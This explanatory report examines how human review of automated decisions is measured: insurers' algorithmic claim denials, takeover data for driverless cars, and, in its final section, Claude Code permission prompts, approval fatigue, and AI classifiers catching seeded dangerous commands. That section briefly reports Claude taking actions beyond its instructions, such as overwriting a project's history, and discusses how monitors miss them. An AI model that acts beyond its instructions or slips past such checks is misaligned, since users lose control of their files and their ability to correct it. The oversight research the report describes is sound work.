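Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had persistent bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed that he had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the test, calling it "not medically necessary". The medical director who signed the denial letter had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

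The system made it worthwhile to deny cheap claims. Former executives said a conventional denial, in which a nurse and a doctor looked at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying was often cheaper. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Until then, it had paid for the test for every condition without looking at the file. Cigna added the test after its staff estimated that PxDx would deny more than 17,800 additional claims a year, also without anyone reviewing the file, and save about $2.4 million.

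### What an average of 1.2 seconds shows

According to internal documents obtained by ProPublica, Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

Spending five minutes on each file would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of nearly 80 full-time doctors over the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors.

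ProPublica does not explain how Cigna calculated the 1.2-second average. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, so the figure may be total time divided by the number of claims. When a doctor signs 50 denials with one click, there is no separate review time for each claim. The former doctor described taking ten seconds for 50 claims, or 0.2 seconds each, while the average implies a minute for 50. Some doctors may have looked down the list before signing, or the former doctor may have been giving a rough figure.

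The average review time is so low that few claims could have had a long review, even if the doctors divided their time unevenly within a batch. Review times cannot be negative, so if the mean is 1.2 seconds, Markov's inequality limits the share of reviews that lasted at least T seconds to 1.2/T. At most 4% of the claims could have had 30 seconds or more. At most 0.4%, or 1,200 claims, could have had five minutes, and only if the doctors spent no time on the rest.

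If the average is accurate and covers all the time the doctors spent, they read almost no files individually. The denials could still have been correct, because a good list could produce correct denials without anyone opening a file. The published figures count only the denials that doctors signed, so they can't be used to calculate an override rate.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete", and that it was incorrect to say Cigna's doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx speeds up payment for common, relatively low-cost tests and treatments. It said the software matches codes and is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm.

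Cigna also says on a fact page that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. It typically does not use PxDx for most ultrasounds, among other procedures. Providers in Cigna's network should not bill patients for services denied through PxDx, and the company stresses that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care.

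Cigna also disputes the account of batch signing. Claims with a mismatch go to a physician for individual review, no more than 50 at a time, according to *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* in the trade publication Becker's. Providers can then resubmit the claim, discuss it with the physician or appeal.

The 94% is the share of claims that PxDx paid, but the dispute is about denials. If the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6%, PxDx handled about 5 million claims in those two months and paid 4.7 million of them. An automatic payment does the patient no harm and needs no doctor, so the payment rate doesn't measure how doctors reviewed the denials. The "less than 1%" figure has an even larger denominator, which includes claims that PxDx never handled.

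At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, a physician would get through 50 claims in a minute, which is enough time to look down a list but not to open 50 files. It is hard to see how physicians could have reviewed claims individually at that speed unless they only glanced at codes.

### A coding error or a medical judgment

For some denials, a reviewer would need to check only the codes. If a procedure code is invalid, the evidence is on the claim, and the patient's medical history would add nothing. The provider can correct the code and resubmit the claim. The review might take only a second or two, and a long one would waste a doctor's time.

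Medical necessity is a different type of decision because it depends on the patient. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no previously documented vitamin D deficiency, although doctors document one with a blood test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. The reviewer considered information that a procedure code and a diagnosis code could not have contained. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that claims in the system lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender.

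Based on Cigna's court filing, PxDx falls in the second category. In its answer to a lawsuit by patients, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an algorithm but admits using it to decide whether certain services are medically necessary.

Fierce Healthcare's *Cigna hit with class action alleging it used an algorithm* reports that Cigna has also defended the system by comparing it with processes at CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people over 65. But the government system that ProPublica describes blocks wrongly coded claims and does not reject payment on medical grounds. The comparison therefore supports checking codes automatically, but not judging medical necessity that way.

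A better defence is that doctors can apply medical judgment once, when they write the list, rather than on every claim. If the list is sound and exceptions are rare, reading each file would seldom change the decision and could cost more than the test. Muney said the list was meant to catch care that Cigna considered unnecessary or even harmful.

An insurer can measure whether exceptions are rare. If independent doctors read the full records for 400 randomly chosen denials, the insurer could estimate the share of wrong denials to within about five percentage points. At 15 minutes per file, this would take 100 hours, the same time that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on all 300,000 denials.

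### The lawsuit against Cigna

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued in July 2023. The main ruling so far is *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. At that stage the court had to take the patients' allegations as true, so it did not decide whether the 1.2-second figure was accurate.

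The patients said their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the system. The judge rejected an interpretation that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", finding that it conflicted with the plans' plain language.

The judge also allowed a claim under a California law that lets only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna again replied that its doctors made the decisions. The judge answered that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm. The average therefore served as evidence of who made the decision, even without a legal minimum review time.

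Cigna won other parts of the motion. It submitted evidence that every PxDx denial comes with a separate letter and that three of the six plaintiffs had received none. Those three offered no contrary evidence, so the court dismissed their claims about PxDx. One was Kisting-Leung, whose claim was for an ultrasound, which fits Cigna's account of what the system covers. Another had a claim denied because of a "missing or invalid" code, the simpler decision type. The court also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

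The surviving claims concern how Cigna reviews requests. On October 30, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

### UnitedHealth and the one per cent target

UnitedHealth, another US insurer, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, which its subsidiary naviHealth built to predict how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. The tool estimates the number of days by comparing a patient with about six million others in a database, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who fractured his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care.

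According to the same account, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours, so staff could not have added a day if the target applied to each patient. If it applied to an average across patients, they would have had to offset an extra day for one patient with a day less for another.

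A low override rate under such a target mainly measures how strongly managers enforce it. Staff may have agreed with the predictions, or they may have thought them too short but followed them for fear of losing their jobs. The Polish advisers were under similar pressure from managers who discouraged changes to a jobseeker's category. The target also makes the tool look more accurate than it is. If staff end coverage on the predicted day, the length of covered stays will match the prediction even when patients still need care.

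Measuring review time would not reveal this problem. An employee could study a patient's records for an hour, conclude that the patient needed another week of care, and still end coverage on the predicted day.

In February 2025, a judge let the contract claims against UnitedHealth proceed. Georgetown Law's litigation tracker page, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), lists a March 9, 2026 order on the plaintiffs' request for internal documents. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that the court told UnitedHealth to hand over information about how it built nH Predict and whether it designed the tool to replace doctors. The case was moving towards a decision on class status over the summer.

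### What reversals on appeal add

An appeal lets a second person correct a denial that the first reviewer approved. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Even if every appeal reached the right result, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%, because no one reviewed the other 99,800 on appeal.

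The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has published better data on a related decision, whether to admit a patient to a facility after a hospital stay. Its two reports cover requests in June 2024 to 19 companies that run Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers nursing facilities that provide short-term skilled care. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers two kinds of hospital care. The shares of hospital-care denials that patients appealed come from Healthcare Dive.

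| Type of admission | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | Possible share of denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Long-term care hospital | About a third | 36% | 12% to 79% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | About a third | 43% | 14% to 81% |

The ranges in the last column rest on the assumption that every appeal reached the right result. The lower figure applies if every unappealed denial was correct, and the upper figure applies if every one was wrong. The reversal rate for nursing facilities is more than twice that for either kind of hospital care, but the ranges overlap too much to show which type of care had the most wrong denials.

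To narrow these ranges, an analyst would have to assume that appealed denials resemble the others, and they probably don't. Patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would push the reversal rate above the overall error rate. But a frail patient with no one to help may accept a wrong denial. The amount at stake also affects who appeals. PxDx denials were typically for bills of a few hundred dollars, and Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal one. On 300,000 denials, that is 15,000 appeals. Even if all of them succeeded, they would show only that at least 5% of the denials were wrong.

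A reversal does not always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake, either. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objected that the federal reports ignored the context of denials, including missing documents and other administrative reasons, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, another article from Becker's. If a hospital supplies a missing document on appeal, both the denial and the reversal may have been reasonable. An insurer may also reverse a denial because contesting the appeal would cost more than paying the claim.

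This may partly explain why UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility denials. Healthcare Dive attributes the high overall rate of 95% largely to UnitedHealth, which received 42% of the appeals. But the other companies must have reversed about 92% of theirs for the overall rate to be that high. Missing paperwork may account for many of these reversals, but first reviews that are overturned this often on appeal need investigation whatever the cause.

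The contractor naviHealth handled half of the nursing-facility requests and denied 14% of them, while insurers denied 11% of the requests they processed themselves. When naviHealth's denials were appealed, insurers reversed 97% of them. These figures cover admissions, not length of stay, so they don't measure nH Predict's error rate. For inpatient rehabilitation, individual insurers' reversal rates ranged from 14% to 86%. A low rate could mean that the denials were careful or that the appeals process was as superficial as the first review. A Cigna doctor rejected van Terheyden's first appeal, and he won only after an outsider reviewed the case.

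### State laws

US states have mostly responded by specifying who must make the decision. The California provision in the Cigna case already reserved denials on medical grounds for licensed professionals. In 2024 a bill called SB 1120 added rules on AI to the same section. The rules also cover algorithms and other software tools, so Cigna's distinction between software and an algorithm would not exempt a system. A tool may not itself deny care as medically unnecessary. A licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

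Arizona's HB 2175, from 2025, requires a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

Neither statute requires insurers to record how long a review took or how often doctors overrode the software. SB 1120 requires insurers to review a tool's performance, use and outcomes periodically, and those reviews could include override rates, but the law does not mention them. An insurer could therefore have little to show a regulator beyond a doctor's name beside every denial, and Cigna's PxDx letters already carried a doctor's signature.

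Older rules are also hard to enforce without records of how doctors review claims. Maryland requires insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible when evaluating each case, and its insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped software's output would struggle to comply. To show that doctors were doing this, the regulator would need their review times or a log of which files they opened.

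The federal inspector general has asked CMS to collect data on each request for advance approval, including the type of service and the contractor involved. Regulators could then compare denials by decision type without waiting for a special investigation. CMS did not clearly agree or disagree, and the inspector general still lists the recommendation as unimplemented.

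## Human takeovers of driverless cars

From 2014 until 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report every year to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) how often people took over from the cars. These reports are the longest public record of an intervention rate, and journalists and campaigners used them to rank the companies.

### What counted as a disengagement

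California called a takeover a "disengagement", meaning that the car left autonomous mode. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required a report if the technology failed or if the test driver had to take control immediately for safety. For cars without a driver, it required a report if the technology had to be deactivated for safety. Takeovers for other reasons, such as parking for lunch, did not have to be reported.

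The DMV's form, *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2020), had one row per disengagement. The company stated whether the car's system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started it. The company also described the cause and gave the location as an interstate, freeway, highway, rural road, street or parking facility. A separate table listed how many miles each car had driven autonomously each month.

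The annual total therefore combined interventions, in which a driver grabs the wheel, with escalations, in which the car detects a fault and hands control to a person.

### One company's rate

Nuro develops self-driving technology that Uber plans to use in robotaxis. Its filing for the year to November 2025 lists 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles, or 1.55 per 1,000 miles, according to Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. That is roughly triple the previous year's rate of 0.49 per 1,000 miles, when Nuro had 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles.

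Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, treats this as evidence that the technology isn't ready. It may be right, but the rate would also have risen if Nuro had moved to harder streets, tested a new vehicle or told its drivers to be more careful. The rate at Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2021, from 0.033 to 0.126 per 1,000 miles, and Waymo attributed the increase to a new vehicle. Nuro also says that its cars have never caused a crash in 1.7 million autonomous miles, but the drivers who took over may have prevented some crashes.

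### Splitting the figure by cause

Breaking disengagements down by cause can make the overall rate more informative. Aurora reported 142 disengagements for 2019, or 10.6 per 1,000 miles, according to Hawkins in *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*. A quarter of them came from a single software issue. Fixing that issue alone would have lowered the rate to about 8 per 1,000 miles.

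According to Consumer Watchdog, 272 of the 341 disengagements in an early report from Google, whose project became Waymo, involved a failure of the technology, such as a broken wire or an odd sensor reading. Drivers started the other 69, a fifth of the total, for safety reasons, and these are the most useful for judging how well the software handles traffic.

By 2022 and 2023, human drivers started an average of 86% of disengagements, as Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) of the US Department of Transportation found in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*. Some drivers had taken over purely out of caution. Where the cause was known, the split was:

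| Cause | Share of disengagements |
|---|---|
| Predicting what other road users will do | 24% |
| Planning the car's own path | 21% |
| Hardware and other system problems | 17% |
| Perceiving objects | 17% |
| Controlling the car | 11% |
| Locating the car on its map | 9% |
| Causes outside the driving system | 1% |

These shares are rough because the DMV gave companies no standard list of causes and the researchers had to sort a lot of repeated wording. Only 4% of the reports had a distinct description.

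The same study describes earlier research on the period from September 2014 to November 2018, when test cars drove 3.67 million miles and disengaged 159,840 times, or about 44 times per 1,000 miles. Two companies filed roughly 147,000 of the reports, so the overall rate is a poor measure of the rest of the industry. Those two companies also described every takeover by a human as "operator takeover", so the earlier researchers excluded both companies from their analysis of causes.

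The share of disengagements started by the car rather than the driver can also change over time. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites research in which disengagements started by the car became rarer while the rate of manual ones stayed high. The paper attributes the high manual rate to people's lack of trust in the technology. But drivers may have had good reason to take over, and a car may disengage itself less often because it fails to detect its own errors.

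### Splitting it by road type

The form does not divide miles by road type, so readers can use it to count a company's disengagements on streets and freeways but not to calculate a rate for each. The two rates can differ a lot. Suppose a company's drivers take over 0.1 times per 1,000 miles on freeways and 2 times on city streets. With 50,000 miles on each, the company reports 105 disengagements, or 1.05 per 1,000 miles. If it moves 40,000 of its street miles to freeways, it reports 29, or 0.29 per 1,000 miles, even though the car is no better on either type of road.

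This is the same mix effect as in the benefits office, except that here the company chooses the mix. A company that avoids difficult streets improves its published figure, but its engineers miss the situations they would learn most from.

### Why companies' figures are hard to compare

In the reports for 2025, the differences between companies look enormous.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
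|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 1.549 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 0.052 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 0.016 |

Chance does not explain even the smaller gap between Waymo and Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon. Zoox had only 20 events, so its rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.010 to 0.025, but even the top of that range is well below Waymo's rate. This does not show that Zoox's cars drive three times as well, because the two companies may test on different roads and count different events. In its announcement of the figures, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the DMV says it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

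If a driver takes over because a cyclist swerves, and engineers later conclude that the car would have responded appropriately, some companies might report the takeover and others might not, according to The Robot Report. Even the DMV's description of the rule doesn't match the rule's text. In 2026 the DMV wrote that the old rule had covered any deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones, but the text covers only technology failures and takeovers that safety requires.

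AutoX, Cruise and Mercedes-Benz reported no disengagements for 2023. Cruise stopped operating late that year because of safety and regulatory problems. The Robot Report says the reason for the zeros is unclear and that they do not necessarily mean there were no disengagements.

Companies also differ in how much of their testing is done with a driver who could take over. In the year to November 2024, test cars covered 552,895 of the companies' 4,498,066 test miles without a driver, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). A company that moves its testing to cars without drivers may report fewer disengagements simply because nobody is at the wheel.

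The largest omission is commercial service, where companies with a deployment permit did not have to report disengagements. According to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*, the state's driverless taxis were carrying passengers for nearly five million miles a month by September 2025, all of them Waymo's. Waymo's filing for the whole year covers 3.3 million miles, less than one month of that service.

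### The companies' objections

Companies with good figures also criticised the metric. Waymo reported 13,219 miles per disengagement for 2019 and Cruise reported 12,221, yet Claims Journal (2020) noted that many of the biggest companies questioned the value of the data. A year earlier, Waymo had argued that disengagements in new territory are "actually a good thing" because each one exposes a problem that engineers can fix. It said it sought out challenging places, The Robot Report reported.

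This is a fair objection to ranking companies by the rate. A test programme that never needs a takeover may have stopped testing anything difficult. But a company could use the same argument to excuse any rate, however bad, unless it also reports where the disengagements happened and whether the problems went away. It could show this by driving the same routes again and publishing the rate for each route.

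If managers want a low takeover figure, drivers may also wait longer before taking over, which makes testing more dangerous. The form would not show this delay. To check whether drivers were taking over at the right moments, a company would need to replay the takeovers and a sample of uneventful driving, and judge in each case whether the car needed help.

### When the car asks for help

A driverless taxi has no test driver, but it can ask a remote worker for advice. It might, for example, send camera images of a blocked street and ask whether to go round. This is an escalation by the system, much like a software agent's question to its user. It does not count as a disengagement because the car stays in autonomous mode. (A remote operator could start a disengagement by deactivating the technology, but the research on 2014 to 2018 found only two cases among the 5,731 it analysed.)

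In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles requested help and how often the answer changed the vehicle's plan. None gave a figure, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Aurora (2026) replied only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, said that companies' numbers are not comparable and could mislead, an objection also raised about disengagement figures.

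Waymo disclosed more about staffing. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The fleet provides over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy workers on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, which is at most 106 seconds per ride. If each request takes ten seconds, that is enough time for about ten requests per ride, but the actual number could be close to zero. The staffing figure is therefore little help in estimating how often cars request help.

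In its letter to the senator, Waymo said requests per mile had fallen materially and the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before a worker answers. It argued that the raw number of requests is therefore not a meaningful measure of the car's performance. That is a good reason to publish all three counts, the requests made, the requests answered and the answers the car followed, rather than none of them.

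The requests also include different types of decisions, from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Motional, another robotaxi developer, gave a rare breakdown. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. Motional credits better lane changing and avoidance for the drop, but the shares alone don't show how the total number of requests changed. It could have fallen by 89% if all other requests stayed constant, or risen fifteenfold if obstacle requests did.

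### How quickly remote workers respond

The companies mostly answered questions about speed by giving their latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the worker. The figures below come from their letters and follow-up correspondence with Markey's office.

| Company | One-way latency in milliseconds | Can a remote worker drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from the Philippines (medians) | No, apart from a tool for edging a stopped car off a fast road |
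| Tesla | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140, worst case 500 | No |
| Motional | 300 to the worker, 80 back | No |
| Nuro | 200 | No |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 | No |
| Aurora | Not given | No |

Latency matters most for remote driving, where research cited by Markey's office suggests that 300 milliseconds can be dangerous. When a remote worker only gives advice, latency is a small part of the delay, because the car also waits for a worker to become available and look at the scene. Waymo says that the average time from request to advice, including transmission and the worker's review, is "a matter of seconds". That figure does not separate waiting from review, so a short average could mean that workers are readily available or that they barely look at the scene.

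A remote worker's fast answer can also be wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it incorrect information, according to Markey's office. The companies all said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, which means the car is supposed to catch the person's errors rather than the reverse. One failure does not show how often the cars catch bad advice, and the companies have not published that rate.

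Waymo says it measures its remote workers' correctness as well as their handling time, and it checks a sample of events. Those internal records would be much more informative than latency, especially if Waymo split them by type of request.

### California's new rules

California abolished disengagement reports under regulations that took effect on 28 April 2026, and the reports published that February are probably the last. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV says it removed the requirement because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had lobbied for a narrower measure, arguing that the old one led to burdensome reporting of routine events.

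The replacement is a count of "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failures". In testing, a company must report a failure when a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably and the test driver takes over in response. Precautionary takeovers no longer count. The DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists several other kinds of event that companies must also report, depending on their permit.

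| Type of operation | Reports in addition to miles and collisions | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | System failures and hard braking | Monthly |
| Testing without a driver | Immobilised vehicles and hard braking | Monthly |
| Deployment | Immobilised vehicles, and system failures in cars that rely on a person to take over | Quarterly |

Monthly reporting began on 26 August, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. Since July, police have been able to issue notices of alleged traffic violations by driverless cars. Companies must pass these notices on to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if an officer marks them as urgent.

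Hard braking is easier to count consistently than takeovers. The DMV's February proposal defined it by speed and deceleration, so a computer can find every event without anyone judging whether each one mattered. Extending some of the reports to commercial service also fills the largest gap in the old data.

The new measure of system failures still requires judgment. If a car misjudges a pedestrian's path and the driver brakes, the company must decide whether the software malfunctioned or just made a poor prediction. Prediction and planning caused 45% of the disengagements with a known cause in 2022 and 2023, so a narrow definition of malfunction could exclude many of the most informative takeovers. Without data on precautionary takeovers, it will also be harder to study how often drivers took over when the car would have handled the situation.

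The regulations require more explanation of remote assistance but no regular count of requests. Under the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company that tests or deploys cars without drivers must describe what triggers a request for help, how quickly workers respond, and the average and maximum latency. This information is part of its safety case, a structured argument that the car is acceptably safe. None of the monthly or quarterly reports in the DMV's memo covers the frequency of these requests. The new regulations don't change the state Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxi companies, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

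## Permission prompts and plans in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission, often dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives approval rates for two kinds of requests and describes a large test of whether people notice a dangerous request.

### What a coding agent asks its user to approve

A coding agent combines a large language model with tools for editing files and running programs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The user starts the agent in a project folder and describes a task in ordinary language. The model then proposes an action, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). A program called a harness carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next action. This loop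 can repeat hundreds of times in a session. The commands run with the user's own privileges, so a bad one can wipe a drive or leak a password.

The harness can pause before an action and ask the user to allow it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, these permission prompts appear before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to the *permission modes* page of Anthropic's product documentation. Each prompt covers a single action.

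A plan covers a whole task. In plan mode, Claude explores the project and writes down its intended changes, but normally edits nothing until the user approves the plan. The user can approve it and let Claude work without routine prompts, approve it but check each edit, or choose "No, keep planning" and tell Claude what to change. Rejecting a plan is therefore often a request for a revision.

A plan approval can involve more or less oversight than it appears to. Users can open a plan in a text editor and rewrite it before Claude proceeds, so an approval may follow substantial corrections. They can also approve a plan by accident, because Shift+Tab, which normally switches between modes, approves the plan if the approval prompt is open.

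### Rejection rates of 3% and 39%

Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of plans. Its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of prompts, so the rejection rate for prompts has fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, or Claude may be proposing fewer actions they object to.

Suppose a session has 100 permission prompts and one plan. Users reject an average of 3 prompts and 0.39 plans, which gives an overall rejection rate of 3.39 / 101, or 3.4%. That figure would barely change if they rejected plans much more or much less often.

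| Share of plans rejected | Average rejections per session | Overall rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 3.0% |
| 39% | 3.39 | 3.4% |
| 100% | 4.00 | 4.0% |

From the overall rate alone, a manager could not tell whether users were approving every plan unread or sending every one back.

Anthropic takes the gap between 3% for permission prompts and 39% for plans as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. They probably do, but part of the gap would exist even if they didn't, because a plan contains many proposals and a user who dislikes one of them may reject the whole plan. If a plan had 16 independent steps, and users objected to each step 3% of the time, as they do with permission prompts, they would reject 1 − 0.97^16, or 39%, of plans.

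Plans also reveal the problems that developers most often want to correct, and a user can spot a misunderstanding in a plan much more easily than in one command out of a hundred. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Asked why they step in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task, 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

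The 3% also leaves out every action that never produced a prompt. Users can write "allow rules" that approve certain commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created one for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and 43% have rules nearly as broad, such as one covering every Python command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts. People who always use that mode have in effect approved everything, but they aren't counted in the 97%.

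Allow rules can make users look more careful. If a user rejects 3 of 100 prompts and then writes a rule covering 60 of the commands they approved, the next 100 actions produce 40 prompts and perhaps the same 3 rejections. The rejection rate rises from 3% to 7.5% without any change in how the user reads the prompts.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic measured the catch rate directly. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

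The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed only 6 that testers had blocked.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
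| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed. Requiring approval from both a tester and the classifier would have blocked 943 commands (89.6%), only about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. People might add more if they saw only the commands the classifier was unsure about, since they would have far fewer prompts to read.

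Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue.

However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not state whether the vendor chose the command's position at random. If not, the late group may have included more people who had clicked through prompts quickly from the start. Fatigue is only part of the problem, because about five in six dangerous commands got through even early in a session.

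### What seeded errors measure

Nobody could have learned any of this from the 97% approval rate. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and users reject 3% of the harmless ones. If they also reject 13.6% of the dangerous prompts, the overall rejection rate is 3.01%. If they reject every dangerous prompt, it is 3.10%. Users approve about 97% of prompts in both cases, even though in the first they let through most of the dangerous ones.

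Seeded errors can distinguish the two groups. Anthropic knew that the vendor had shown 1,053 dangerous commands, so it could count every approval as a miss.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose similar tests for AI companies, where AI systems now do most of the checking of other AI systems' work. They cite as precedents airport X-ray screening and US clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples or face sanctions. Testers would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and measure the share that got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. The equivalent figure in Anthropic's experiment is 10.4% (110 of 1,053). Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people who review what AI monitors flag.

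Seeded errors should resemble the errors that actually occur. The commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous, and subtler ones would probably have got past even more testers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who checked agents' work missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

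Seeding only dangerous commands also leaves the false override rate unknown. A tester who rejected every prompt would have scored 100%, and Anthropic does not report how often testers rejected harmless ones. Anthropic does report that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, so that version was not catching dangerous commands simply by blocking nearly everything.

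The experiment did not include plans, so it does not show whether the 39% rejection rate reflects good judgment. Users might send back plans over style and still approve one that would delete a database. Pistillo and colleagues suggest a suitable test for important decisions at AI companies: seeding flawed proposals from AI agents and recording what share the people in charge override.

### Whether developers at work would do better

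The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and developers whose files are at risk may read prompts more carefully, in which case 13.6% is too low. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them. Pistillo and colleagues think such tests plausibly overstate how much people catch in ordinary work, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

The experiment also removed an advantage that users have over the classifier, which is knowing what they meant. When Anthropic examined the classifier's misses in an earlier test, it found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The person who typed the request would know that, but a tester working on an artificial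 task would have to guess.

That earlier test used 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 were collected because an employee had refused them, so people do sometimes catch such actions.

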